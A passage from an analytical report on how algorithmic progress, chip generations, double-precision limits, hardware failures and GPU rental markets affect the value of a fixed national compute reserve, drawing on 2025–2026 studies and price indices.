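But 3,360x is an extrapolation to roughly 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments. Varying the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, and a well-tuned one might do better than the fitted line. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but the direction of the effect has decent support because the advantage grew within the tested range.

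The experiments also hold the training data fixed. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain in recent years may come from better data rather than better algorithms. A reserve could use those gains only if it could get the data.

### What this means for a small reserve

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small developers have. They estimate that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 for a training budget of 10¹⁶ operations was perhaps 20x, or about 1.3x a year, which was slower than the improvement in hardware.

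It would be wrong to apply 1.3x to a national reserve just because the reserve is smaller than a frontier cluster, since it can still have far more compute than these experiments used. The machine from the first section, which performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, would complete 10¹⁶ operations in a hundredth of a second. At full speed, it would reach the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations in under four hours.

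A reserve's value for training depends on whether the next algorithmic improvements give larger gains at larger scale. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. Suppose a reserve has 1,000 similar chips, the frontier developer has 100,000, and both train for the same time. If the next major design improves on the Transformer as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the reserve would get about a sixth of the developer's gain, because it has a hundredth of the compute and the gain shrinks by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold reduction. If the next improvements resemble better normalisation, both would gain equally. There were only two scale-dependent changes in a decade, which is too few to tell which case is more likely.

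Historical rates may also overstate the gains for a fixed stock of chips. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and nobody invents anything new. Their efficiency still appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs rises with compute. The gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x, so the growth rate on that baseline is zero. A reserve that already runs Transformers and never adds chips would get none of the 63% growth. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that gains don't depend on scale, because they lacked the data to test this, so their 6x figure may be too high for a reserve of fixed size.

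A reserve used for inference rather than training can run a downloaded model, and so benefit from the gains its developer achieved at large scale. Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few GPUs can run even a frontier model. The relevant rate of algorithmic progress is then the rate for inference.

The newest estimate of this kind, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), separates efficiency, the work that a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of tasks AI can perform at all. The distinction is useful for a reserve because greater efficiency lets the same chips screen more compounds, while greater capability might let them design the follow-up experiment, which the older model could not do with any number of chips.

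Tadepalli models whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. He pools four estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves and gets 2.5x a year, with a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x. The estimate he considers closest to the right quantity is a 3.2x yearly fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The other three concern training. The rate of efficiency improvement accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his model's answer, more than all the other inputs together.

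Several estimates of algorithmic progress are close to 3x a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a 3x estimate from the prices of AI models. But the eight-month figure is about training and the price-based one is about inference, and there is no obvious reason why the two rates should be equal. The price-based estimate is also the source of Tadepalli's 3.2x, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

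### Prices per token, per score and per task

Companies rarely publish how many operations their models use, but they publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell among the models that offered the best performance for their price.

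On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 11.5x. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7x a year (5.3x to 25.9x). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the estimate was 4.7x a year, but it came from 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

A price can fall because the model needs fewer operations, because each operation costs less on newer hardware, or because the seller accepts a smaller margin. The yearly fall is the product of the three:

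price fall = g_a · g_h · g_m

where g_a stands for algorithms, g_h for hardware and g_m for margins. To estimate margins, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared all models with open-weight ones, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell at close to cost. For hardware they used an existing estimate that the cost of a given performance falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. What remains is their estimate for algorithms, in a broad sense that includes better data and distillation.

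| Benchmark | Price fall per year | Algorithms | Hardware | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 3.2x | 1.43x | 1.15x |
| AIME | 11.7x | 3.3x | 1.43x | 2.5x |

The prices fell at very different rates, yet the part due to algorithms is almost the same. A reserve that owns its chips gets only this part, about 3x. One that buys access at market prices gets the whole fall, provided that its contract doesn't fix the price in advance. (Rents for the chips themselves are a separate matter.)

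The 3x estimate is less certain than the agreement suggests. Its 90% intervals run from 1.5x to 6.8x on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4x to 7.9x on AIME. It also depends on tracking only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85x, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse, although the interval extends to 1.7x. The researchers attribute this to developers also optimising for speed and other abilities. An operator free to choose the best-value model for each job should come closer to 3x.

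Prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance. They fell 31x a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, against 1.7x in the lowest range. If a reserve's work requires a newly reached capability, its costs may fall sharply within a year, while a reserve that does simple classification would save less.

While the price of a fixed score fell, running the leading model on these benchmarks cost between 3x and 18x more each year, because leading models were larger and used more tokens per question. On GPQA Diamond, the best models available at a low fixed cost stopped improving much. If responding to the emergency requires the best model of the day, the work required in the coverage ratio, R, can therefore grow at least as fast as efficiency.

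*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices. It matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It estimated that, for a model of constant capability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7x, from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Following the same models from month to month would show a fall of only 7%, because sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

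Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026, though the interval is wide enough to allow a moderate one. If hardware costs fell by the same 1.43x a year as in *The Price of Progress*, algorithms and margins together account for less than 1.2x of the 1.7x total. That would be bad for the owner of old chips, but list prices don't have to follow costs, and sellers facing strong demand may have kept the savings.

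The price of a completed task should be the most useful measure for a reserve, because a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task if it uses many more of them. The evidence on this measure is also the most divided. Zhu reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13x a year since 2023. He couldn't establish any fall in his own data, and he withdrew a per-task result that he had published in August 2026. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't refute the 13x estimate.

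Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different costs. Emberson and Roodman track the costs of a buyer who always switches to the cheapest way of getting a result, while Zhu averages over everything on sale, including models that such a buyer would never choose. Earlier studies that tracked the model with the lowest price per token found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the performance required. Those studies included 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and didn't count the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Zhu's data cover more recent months, and half of the decline he found depends on two of them.

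The operator of a reserve resembles the buyer who switches to the best-value model, as long as it can test and approve new models quickly. If a security review takes a year, the operator is always using last year's best-value model. Its efficiency would eventually improve at the same rate as the buyer's, but if that rate is 3x a year, each job would take three times as much compute as it would on the current best-value model.

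### How long until a fixed stock does ten times the work

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a fixed stock of chips does ten times its original work after

t = ln 10 / ln g

years. The table applies this to the main estimates. It assumes that the old chips can run the new methods, which is an engineering question.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range | Years to ten times the work |
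|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training at 10¹⁶ operations | 1.3x | not given | 8.5 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, inference and training | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x | 2.5 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Inference for a fixed score | 3x | about 1.4x–8x | 2.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training, most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x | 1.3 |
| MIRI, low end | Training, catching up | 16x | see next row | 0.8 |
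| MIRI, high end | Training, catching up | 60x | 16x–60x | 0.6 |

The high rates are hard to believe over long periods. At 16x a year, a fixed stock of compute would do about 4,000 times its original work after three years, a longer period than MIRI studied. For a short emergency, in which the reserve would mostly run existing models, 2.5x to 3x seems the most defensible assumption at present. Even with that assumption, the date of the tenfold gain is uncertain. A holder who planned on 6x and got 2.5x would wait about 15 months longer than expected. At 1.5x, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the gain would take more than five and a half years in total.

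## Engineering evidence on what older chips can run

At the rates of algorithmic improvement that seem most defensible, a fixed stock of chips would do ten times its original work after two to two and a half years, but only if the old chips can use every new method in full. Often they can use only part of a method, because developers tune their methods for the chips they are buying. A method that triples output on a 2026 chip might double it on a 2020 chip, or leave it unchanged.

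The usable share, u, is the part of a gain that reaches the old chip. If a method multiplies output by G on the hardware where its developers measured it, and by G_old on the stored chip, then

u = ln G_old / ln G

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year on new chips, it grows by g^u on old ones, so an old chip gets the whole gain at u = 1 and none at u = 0. With g = 3 and u = 0.5, the stock's efficiency grows 1.7x a year, and it can do ten times the work after 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

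### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to represent each number. FP64 (double precision) uses 64 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, which neural networks tolerate well. Halving the bits halves the memory a model needs, and a chip with circuits for the smaller format can usually do at least twice as many operations per second.

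The table gives peak figures per chip. They come from Nvidia's data sheet for the 2020 A100 and its specifications for the GB200, the GB300 and Rubin, which is now in production. Lockwood, whose website catalogues supercomputer hardware, lists the same GB300 rates for AI work. The GB200 contains the B200 chip, and the GB300 contains its successor, the B300.

| | A100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
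| FP64, trillion operations per second | 9.7 (19.5 for matrices) | 40 | 1.3 | 33 |
| BF16 | 312 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | none | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | none | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 186 | 278 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 2.0 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Link to other chips, TB per second | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 |

Rubin's BF16 rate is 13 times the A100's. But the gap is 112-fold if Rubin runs a model in FP4 while the A100 has to expand the same numbers to BF16 before multiplying them. The A100 can multiply 4-bit and 8-bit integers, so an operator could convert the model to one of those formats, but would have to check that its answers are still good.

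The A100 gets part of the benefit without any conversion. It can store the weights in 4 bits and expand them only for computation, which cuts the data it must read from memory to a quarter of what BF16 requires.

### Memory and the links between chips

To produce a token, a model's chips must read all the weights that the token uses. For 49 billion weights, that is 98 GB in BF16 or about 25 GB in FP4. A single A100 would need 48 milliseconds to read the BF16 version and 12 for the FP4 version, however fast its arithmetic. Operators share each reading of the weights among many users, but each user's conversation also takes up memory.

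SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs public speed tests, reports in *InferenceX Articles* that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each chip generation. Latency, the wait for a single piece of data, has not improved. An old chip is therefore no worse than a new one at work that consists mostly of such waits.

The speed of much scientific software depends on memory bandwidth. Slides hosted by Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility (ALCF, 2021) compare the A100 with the older V100 on nine scientific programs. The A100 was 1.5 to 2.1 times faster, close to its 1.7-fold advantage in bandwidth. If a reserve's hurricane models also depend on bandwidth, chips one generation older would run them at roughly half the speed, a much smaller gap than the FP4 comparison suggests.

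When a model does not fit on one chip, the speed of the links between chips matters. Nvidia's fast links join 72 chips in a GB200 or Rubin rack, but typically only four or eight in older machines. Data going beyond that group must cross an ordinary cluster network. On Delta, a University of Illinois machine with many A100s, that network carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second in each direction, while the links inside a server carry 600 GB a second in total. Adding old chips until a model fits can therefore leave them waiting for data from one another.

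### One model on different generations

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its developers published most of the weights in FP4 and the rest in FP8. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with an open-source program, gives the file size as about 893 GB in one place and 960 GB in another, apparently because the first figure is in binary gigabytes and the second in decimal. The table uses 960 GB. An H200, from the generation between the A100 and the B200, has 141 GB of memory.

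| Chip | Fewest chips that hold the weights | Usual set | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second for the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12, with no memory to spare | no listed set-up | no figure | no figure |
| H200 | 7 | 8 | 344 | about 2,750 |
| B200 | 6 | 8 | 2,178 | about 17,400 |

Holding the model entirely in BF16 would take 3.2 TB of memory, or at least 40 A100s. Four GB300s are enough in theory, but the operator also needs memory for users' conversations.

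The B200 speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* and the H200 speed from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T*. The B200 is 6.3 times as fast per chip and gives each user 30 tokens a second, compared with 19 on the H200. The tests may not match in every detail, so the ratio is approximate. If a health ministry had to process a billion tokens of hospital records in an epidemic, a server with eight B200s would take about 16 hours and one with eight H200s a little over four days. The ministry would need seven H200 servers to match one B200 server.

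The gap is larger than peak specifications would suggest. The B200 has 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth and about 2.5 times its FP8 rate. The rest of the gap probably comes partly from the B200's FP4 circuits, which the H200 lacks, and partly from its larger free memory. With the weights spread evenly across eight GPUs, each H200 has about 21 GB left for conversations and each B200 has about 66 GB, so the newer server can serve more users at once.

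### Software support

Software can change what a chip can run long after its purchase. In Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a set of deployment instructions, the H200 could handle only 86,016 tokens of text at a time because it ran out of memory, while the B200 could handle a million. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, for the August 2026 release, lists the full 1,048,576 tokens for every chip it covers, including the H200. That is a twelvefold increase for the H200, though the newer set-up may use more of them.

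Other improvements have not carried over to the H200. In speculative decoding, a small add-on model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, which normally speeds up answers. Nvidia leaves it off on the H200 because it greatly reduced speed in tests with the August release. SGLang, another program for serving models, also marks some FP4 set-ups as unsupported on that chip.

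Software tuning can matter more than the chip. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that V4's performance improved 100-fold within 26 days of its release. The chips in the article's title are all recent, from Huawei, Nvidia and AMD. On another model, SemiAnalysis found that a specialised program on B200s answered a single user about three times as fast as ordinary software on the newer GB300. Older chips can also benefit from tuning, but only if engineers still spend time on them.

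Some private models run only on recent chips. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, the newest versions of ChatGPT require Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, the GB200 family, while Anthropic's Mythos can run on the previous generation of chips, though less efficiently. A reserve of older chips could therefore have ample capacity and still be unable to run the model its operators want.

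### Double precision and Sandia's problem

The decline in double-precision (FP64) performance that worries Sandia National Laboratories is steeper on the GB300 than on Rubin. An A100 is rated for at least seven times as many FP64 operations per second as a GB300. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured about 36 trillion FP64 operations per second on a B200 and 1.1 trillion on a GB300 when multiplying large matrices. Rubin recovers most of the loss, but at 33 trillion it remains below the B200's rated 40 trillion.

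Sandia uses FP64 to simulate, for example, how hypersonic nuclear weapons move through the atmosphere. Its high-performance computing manager, Steve Monk, told reporters that the outlook was "a bit stressful" and that he was worried about supply as well as chip design, Republic World reports. Nvidia replied that it remains committed to scientific computing.

Nvidia's technical answer is to emulate FP64 using the Ozaki method. Software splits each FP64 matrix into several low-precision ones, multiplies those on the AI circuits and combines the results. On a GB300, this raised the speed for the largest matrices from 1.1 to about 74 trillion operations a second, but for very small matrices it was slower than the chip's native FP64. It can also triple the memory required. More seriously for Sandia, it helps only programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, and ten of the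 eleven applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined do not. All the researchers work for AMD, which is preparing a rival chip with strong FP64, but they are just as critical of AMD's own AI chip, the MI455X, which reaches only 5 trillion FP64 operations a second.

Matsuoka (2026), who directs the computational science centre at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, argues the opposite in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. Memory speed limits many scientific programs, so a chip needs only enough arithmetic to keep up with the data. In his model, emulation on the B300 and Rubin can supply it, and every workload he studied runs at least as fast as on the H100, an older chip with strong FP64, if programmers keep the intermediate results on the chip. He concedes that three-dimensional Fourier transforms, a common step in physics codes, would still run well below the speed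 that memory allows. His results are projections, and he leaves the full measurements to a later paper.

Both sides accept that the chips' own FP64 has become a bottleneck, but they disagree about how many programs can use emulation instead. A B300 can read 8 TB a second but do only 1.3 trillion FP64 operations in that time, or 0.16 per byte. A simple heat-flow calculation needs about 0.5 operations per byte, so it could run at 4 trillion operations a second if memory were the only limit, but the chip's FP64 hardware holds it to 1.3 trillion. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that about 50 of the 131 program components they measured would hit this kind of limit on Rubin, and about 100 on the MI455X. Until someone shows emulation working in full weapons codes, a laboratory has good reason to keep its older machines.

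Sandia National Laboratories is also trying accelerators from the Israeli start-up NextSilicon. Sandia's *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* describes Spectra, a prototype with 128 of them. NextSilicon announced in May that the machine had met all the acceptance requirements (*Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance*, 2026). Sandia planned to decide in the autumn whether to try programs closer to real weapons work. A contract that promised such a laboratory "the newest chips" could leave it worse off than one that specified FP64 performance.

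### Failures in use and in storage

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of records from Delta's 1,168 GPUs. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day. Large jobs are more exposed to failures because they need many servers at once. If failures are independent, all 125 servers in a 1,000-chip reserve would be working only 53% of the time (0.995¹²⁵). Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to handle failures.

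Memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. The weakest part was a small processor that takes over management tasks from the main computer, and one of its failures took a server offline for 23 hours. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites older studies of disks and memory in which actual failure rates were well above manufacturers' specifications. Planners should therefore use operating records where they exist.

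These records cover machines in service, so they provide little evidence about chips that spend years switched off. Storage protects chips from heat and load, but it also hides faults. On Delta, one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. A fault in a stored chip could last until the reserve is needed in an emergency. Regular test runs would catch such faults and show whether current software still works on the machine.

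### When an old chip costs more than a new one

According to Nvidia, an A100 uses 400 watts at full power, which comes to about 1.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per BF16 operation. A GB300 uses up to 1,400 watts, or 0.56 picojoules per operation in BF16 and 0.09 in FP4.

Whether these savings justify a purchase depends on how often the reserve runs and whether it has room to spare. Suppose one new chip does the work of S old ones. Keeping the old chips costs more than buying and running the new one if

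S · k_old · c > k_new · c + P / L

Here k is the power each chip needs in kilowatts, including cooling, c is the yearly cost of supplying and housing one kilowatt, P is the new chip's price and L is its life in years.

Take 0.8 kW for an A100 and its share of the server and cooling, and 2.5 kW for a Rubin chip, since Nvidia fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site. Let the new chip cost $50,000 and last four years, electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and rented space $1,800 a year per kilowatt. (Apart from the Rubin power figure, these inputs are illustrative.)

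| Use of the reserve | Replacement pays if one new chip does the work of |
|---|---|
| Rented space, running all year | more than 9 old chips |
| Rented space, running one month a year | more than 11 |
| Free space, running all year | more than 25 |
| Free space, running one month a year | more than 270 |

By peak rates, one Rubin chip can replace 13 A100s in BF16 but only two or three in FP64. If the Rubin chip uses FP4 while the A100s use BF16, it can replace 112. An AI reserve in rented space should therefore replace its A100s, even if it runs for only a month each year. An AI reserve that has free space and runs only in rare emergencies should keep them, and a weapons laboratory should keep them in all four cases.

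The calculation changes if the site can't get more electricity. On these assumptions, one megawatt supports 1,250 A100s or 400 Rubin chips, and the Rubin chips would do about four times as much BF16 work. In FP64, the two sets would do about the same amount of work, except on large matrices, where the A100s would do nearly twice as much.

### What the building can take

A site with enough electricity may still be unable to house new chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* describes a rack of 72 chips at 1,400 watts each, or about 100 kilowatts before counting the other components. The chips in four eight-chip A100 servers use about 13 kilowatts, and Nvidia sells a version of the A100 that needs only air cooling. Nvidia describes the Rubin trays as fully liquid-cooled, so a building designed for air-cooled servers would need new pipes and pumps as well as heavier power feeds.

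Coolant can enter a Rubin rack at 45°C, which should reduce the need for chillers, but the rack still needs plumbing. Retrofitting is slower at secure sites. The US intelligence agencies' chip request is partly for facilities that can support Grace Blackwell, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that their cloud providers would face a significant delay even with the funding. A reserve can make little use of a right to replacement chips if its building can't power or cool them.

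### Bounds on the usable share

For a single advance, the usable share can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and sometimes falls outside that range. It is 0 if the new model doesn't run on the old chip. It should be near 1 for a method that only reduces the number of operations and uses a format the old chip already supports. Turning on speculative decoding on the H200 would give a negative share, because it would slow the chip down.

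The DeepSeek example gives a rough estimate of u for a whole model. According to vLLM, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, at a context of a million tokens, a gain of 3.7x. The B200 ran V4 Pro 6.3 times as fast as the H200. The difference in their FP8 rates explains a factor of about 2.5, which leaves another factor of about 2.5. If the B200 got the full 3.7x gain and the H200 missed that remaining factor, the H200 gained about 1.5x, and u is ln 1.5 / ln 3.7, or about 0.3.

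This estimate is fragile. The B200 tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens, where V4's savings may be smaller. The B200's extra memory would probably have helped it with V3.2 too, in which case the H200 missed less of the gain and u is higher. But the B200 also answered each user faster, so the real gap between the chips is wider than 6.3x. For long coding sessions that reuse earlier text, SemiAnalysis has results for the GB300 but not the H200.

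For AI work on chips one generation old, it seems reasonable to assume that 0.3 to 1 of the efficiency gain on new hardware carries over, measured on a logarithmic scale, though the share could be lower for A100s. If efficiency on new hardware triples each year, a fixed stock of older chips would need between two and seven years to do ten times its original work. An operator could narrow the range by running the old and new models on both the old and new chips.

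## Market evidence on chip rents and depreciation

Estimates of demand elasticity do not show whether better algorithms raise or lower what an existing chip earns. Rental prices since 2023 are a more direct test, but a rough one, because chip supply and the uses of AI also changed over that period.

### Rents from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that came between the A100 and the B200. The composite index combines prices from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), specialist GPU clouds and marketplaces. The contract prices cover the middle half of prices in a monthly survey. All prices are in dollars per chip per hour.

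| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | no figure | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | no figure | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
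| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, from $3.05 to $1.70. By March 2026 it had risen 38%, to $2.35. Algorithms improved throughout, so their progress alone can't explain the reversal. Supply explains much of the early fall. Willison (2024) relays an analysis by Eugene Cheah, the founder of a model-hosting company, in which H100 rents dropped from $8 to $2 an hour, partly because customers resold capacity they had reserved and fewer new companies set out to build large models.

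H100 renters did much better than owners. The midpoint rent on a one-year contract in April 2026 was 21% below its level three years earlier. If efficiency tripled every year and the H100 could use the whole gain, the cost of a fixed job fell about 34-fold over those three years. With a usable share of 0.3, the low end of the range for chips one generation old, the cost fell 3.4-fold.

Later in 2026 rents rose for all three chips compared here, though the size of the increase differs between indices. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report, gives figures from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* takes medians of listed on-demand prices, and Akash Network, a cloud vendor, cites its August edition. The venture capital firm a16z used a third index, from Ornn, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports its results.

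| Index and date (2026) | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, January | no figure | just under $2 | just under $5 |
| Silicon Data, August | no figure | nearly $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| Sarı, August | no figure | $3.38 | $6.22 |
| Sarı, November | $1.94 | $3.92 | $7.99 |
| Ornn, change from January to October | up | up 35% | up 120% |

*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same Ornn data but puts the H100's rise at 54% and the A100's at 9%. Its figures for all chips run from 9% to 143%. Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents stood above a straight-line decline over six years. The Russian reporter probably mixed up the two measures, so the A100's rise is less certain than the H100's.

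Price levels are even harder to compare than changes. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, includes a September 2026 price check that puts an H100 at about $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist clouds and $7 to $11 from hyperscalers. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that Ornn's B200 index stood at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 six weeks later, but Silicon Data already had the B200 near $5 in January. A reserve's holder should follow one index over time and not splice several together.

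Rents for the oldest chips did not recover. For models from before 2020, such as the V100, the median listed rent in Sarı's index fell 40%, from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. The providers in the index change from month to month, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But a reserve that keeps its chips for eight or nine years shouldn't assume that their rents will recover as the A100's did.

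### Sold-out capacity and longer contracts

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, by March 2026 it was becoming impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. Customers who had on-demand chips refused to give them up, and buyers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Yet the composite index barely moved, going from $2.82 in January to $2.80 in March. Providers seldom change on-demand prices, so a shortage in this market reduces availability before it raises prices, and a planner who watched only the index would have missed this one.

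*The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, raised prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Other evidence fits a general shift toward longer commitments. SemiAnalysis found that providers were demanding longer terms and more prepayment, and that some customers were renewing H100 contracts for four years. According to a CoreWeave executive cited in Rallies' *CoreWeave 2026 Compute Capacity Sold Out*, typical terms had grown from about three years to five or six within two years.

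The shift is less clear in CoreWeave's figures. In CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief said contracts for new capacity averaged about five years, unchanged from before. The minimum could rise without changing the average if the big customers were already signing for five years. Terms also did not lengthen everywhere. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) describes an August loan secured on contracts that average about three years. CoreWeave said the loan would help it serve companies that prefer shorter commitments.

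For an emergency buyer, the minimum contract length can matter more than the hourly rate. Suppose a health ministry needs 1,000 H100s for 20 days. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would pay $1.4 million. If the only seller requires a three-year contract at $2.35, it would pay about $62 million, minus whatever it recovers by subletting.

### The DeepSeek episode

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors reacted to news of an efficiency gain by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The fall in Nvidia's shares came a week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning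 model built on V3.

Chip sales grew over the following year, so the sellers were wrong if they feared that the world would need fewer chips. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $35.6 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025 and $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October.

Rents fell, but more slowly than before. Between the fourth quarter of 2024 and January 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite fell 28% and the midpoint of one-year contracts fell 11%. Over an earlier period of similar length, starting in the second half of 2023, they had fallen 41% and 33%, respectively.

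Other accounts of 2025 are roughly compatible with this. a16z's *Charts of the Week* shows H100 and A100 rents falling over the spring and summer and then steadying, and reports that CoreWeave's H100 customers were renewing at only 5% below their original price. PC Gamer quotes CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee as saying that A100-generation prices rose during 2025 and that H100-generation prices stayed within about 10% of where they began. McBee sells this capacity, but his H100-generation figure is close to SemiAnalysis' 11%.

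The episode is decent evidence against a collapse in demand, but it can't show that DeepSeek's methods increased demand. Nobody can observe 2025 without DeepSeek, and most observers expected the large numbers of Blackwell chips that reached the market that year to push H100 rents down sharply. SemiAnalysis offers some support for a positive effect, attributing the firm demand for H100s in late 2025 partly to the rapid adoption of open-weight models, the kind that DeepSeek publishes.

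### The Jevons argument and its rivals

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power was worth using for more things. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* applies the idea to GPUs. More efficient chips and models make each job cheaper, so more jobs become worth doing, and total use of compute rises.

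Higher use raises a chip's rent only if buyers also spend more in total, and spending has grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while the price of a given level of AI performance fell. But we can't tell from that growth how much Anthropic would have spent if the price had stayed the same.

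Rents also rose for several other reasons, some unrelated to algorithms. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading toward four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra memory cost them, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, so less capacity reached the market. AI companies had also raised large sums from investors and wanted GPUs.

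New uses also added demand, above all coding agents and image and video generation. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that older GPUs would rent for much less without coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and that sellers can't know whether comparable new uses will keep appearing. Tunguz finds that jumps in B200 rents coincide with major model releases. This is weak evidence, because such releases are so frequent that almost any jump would fall near one.

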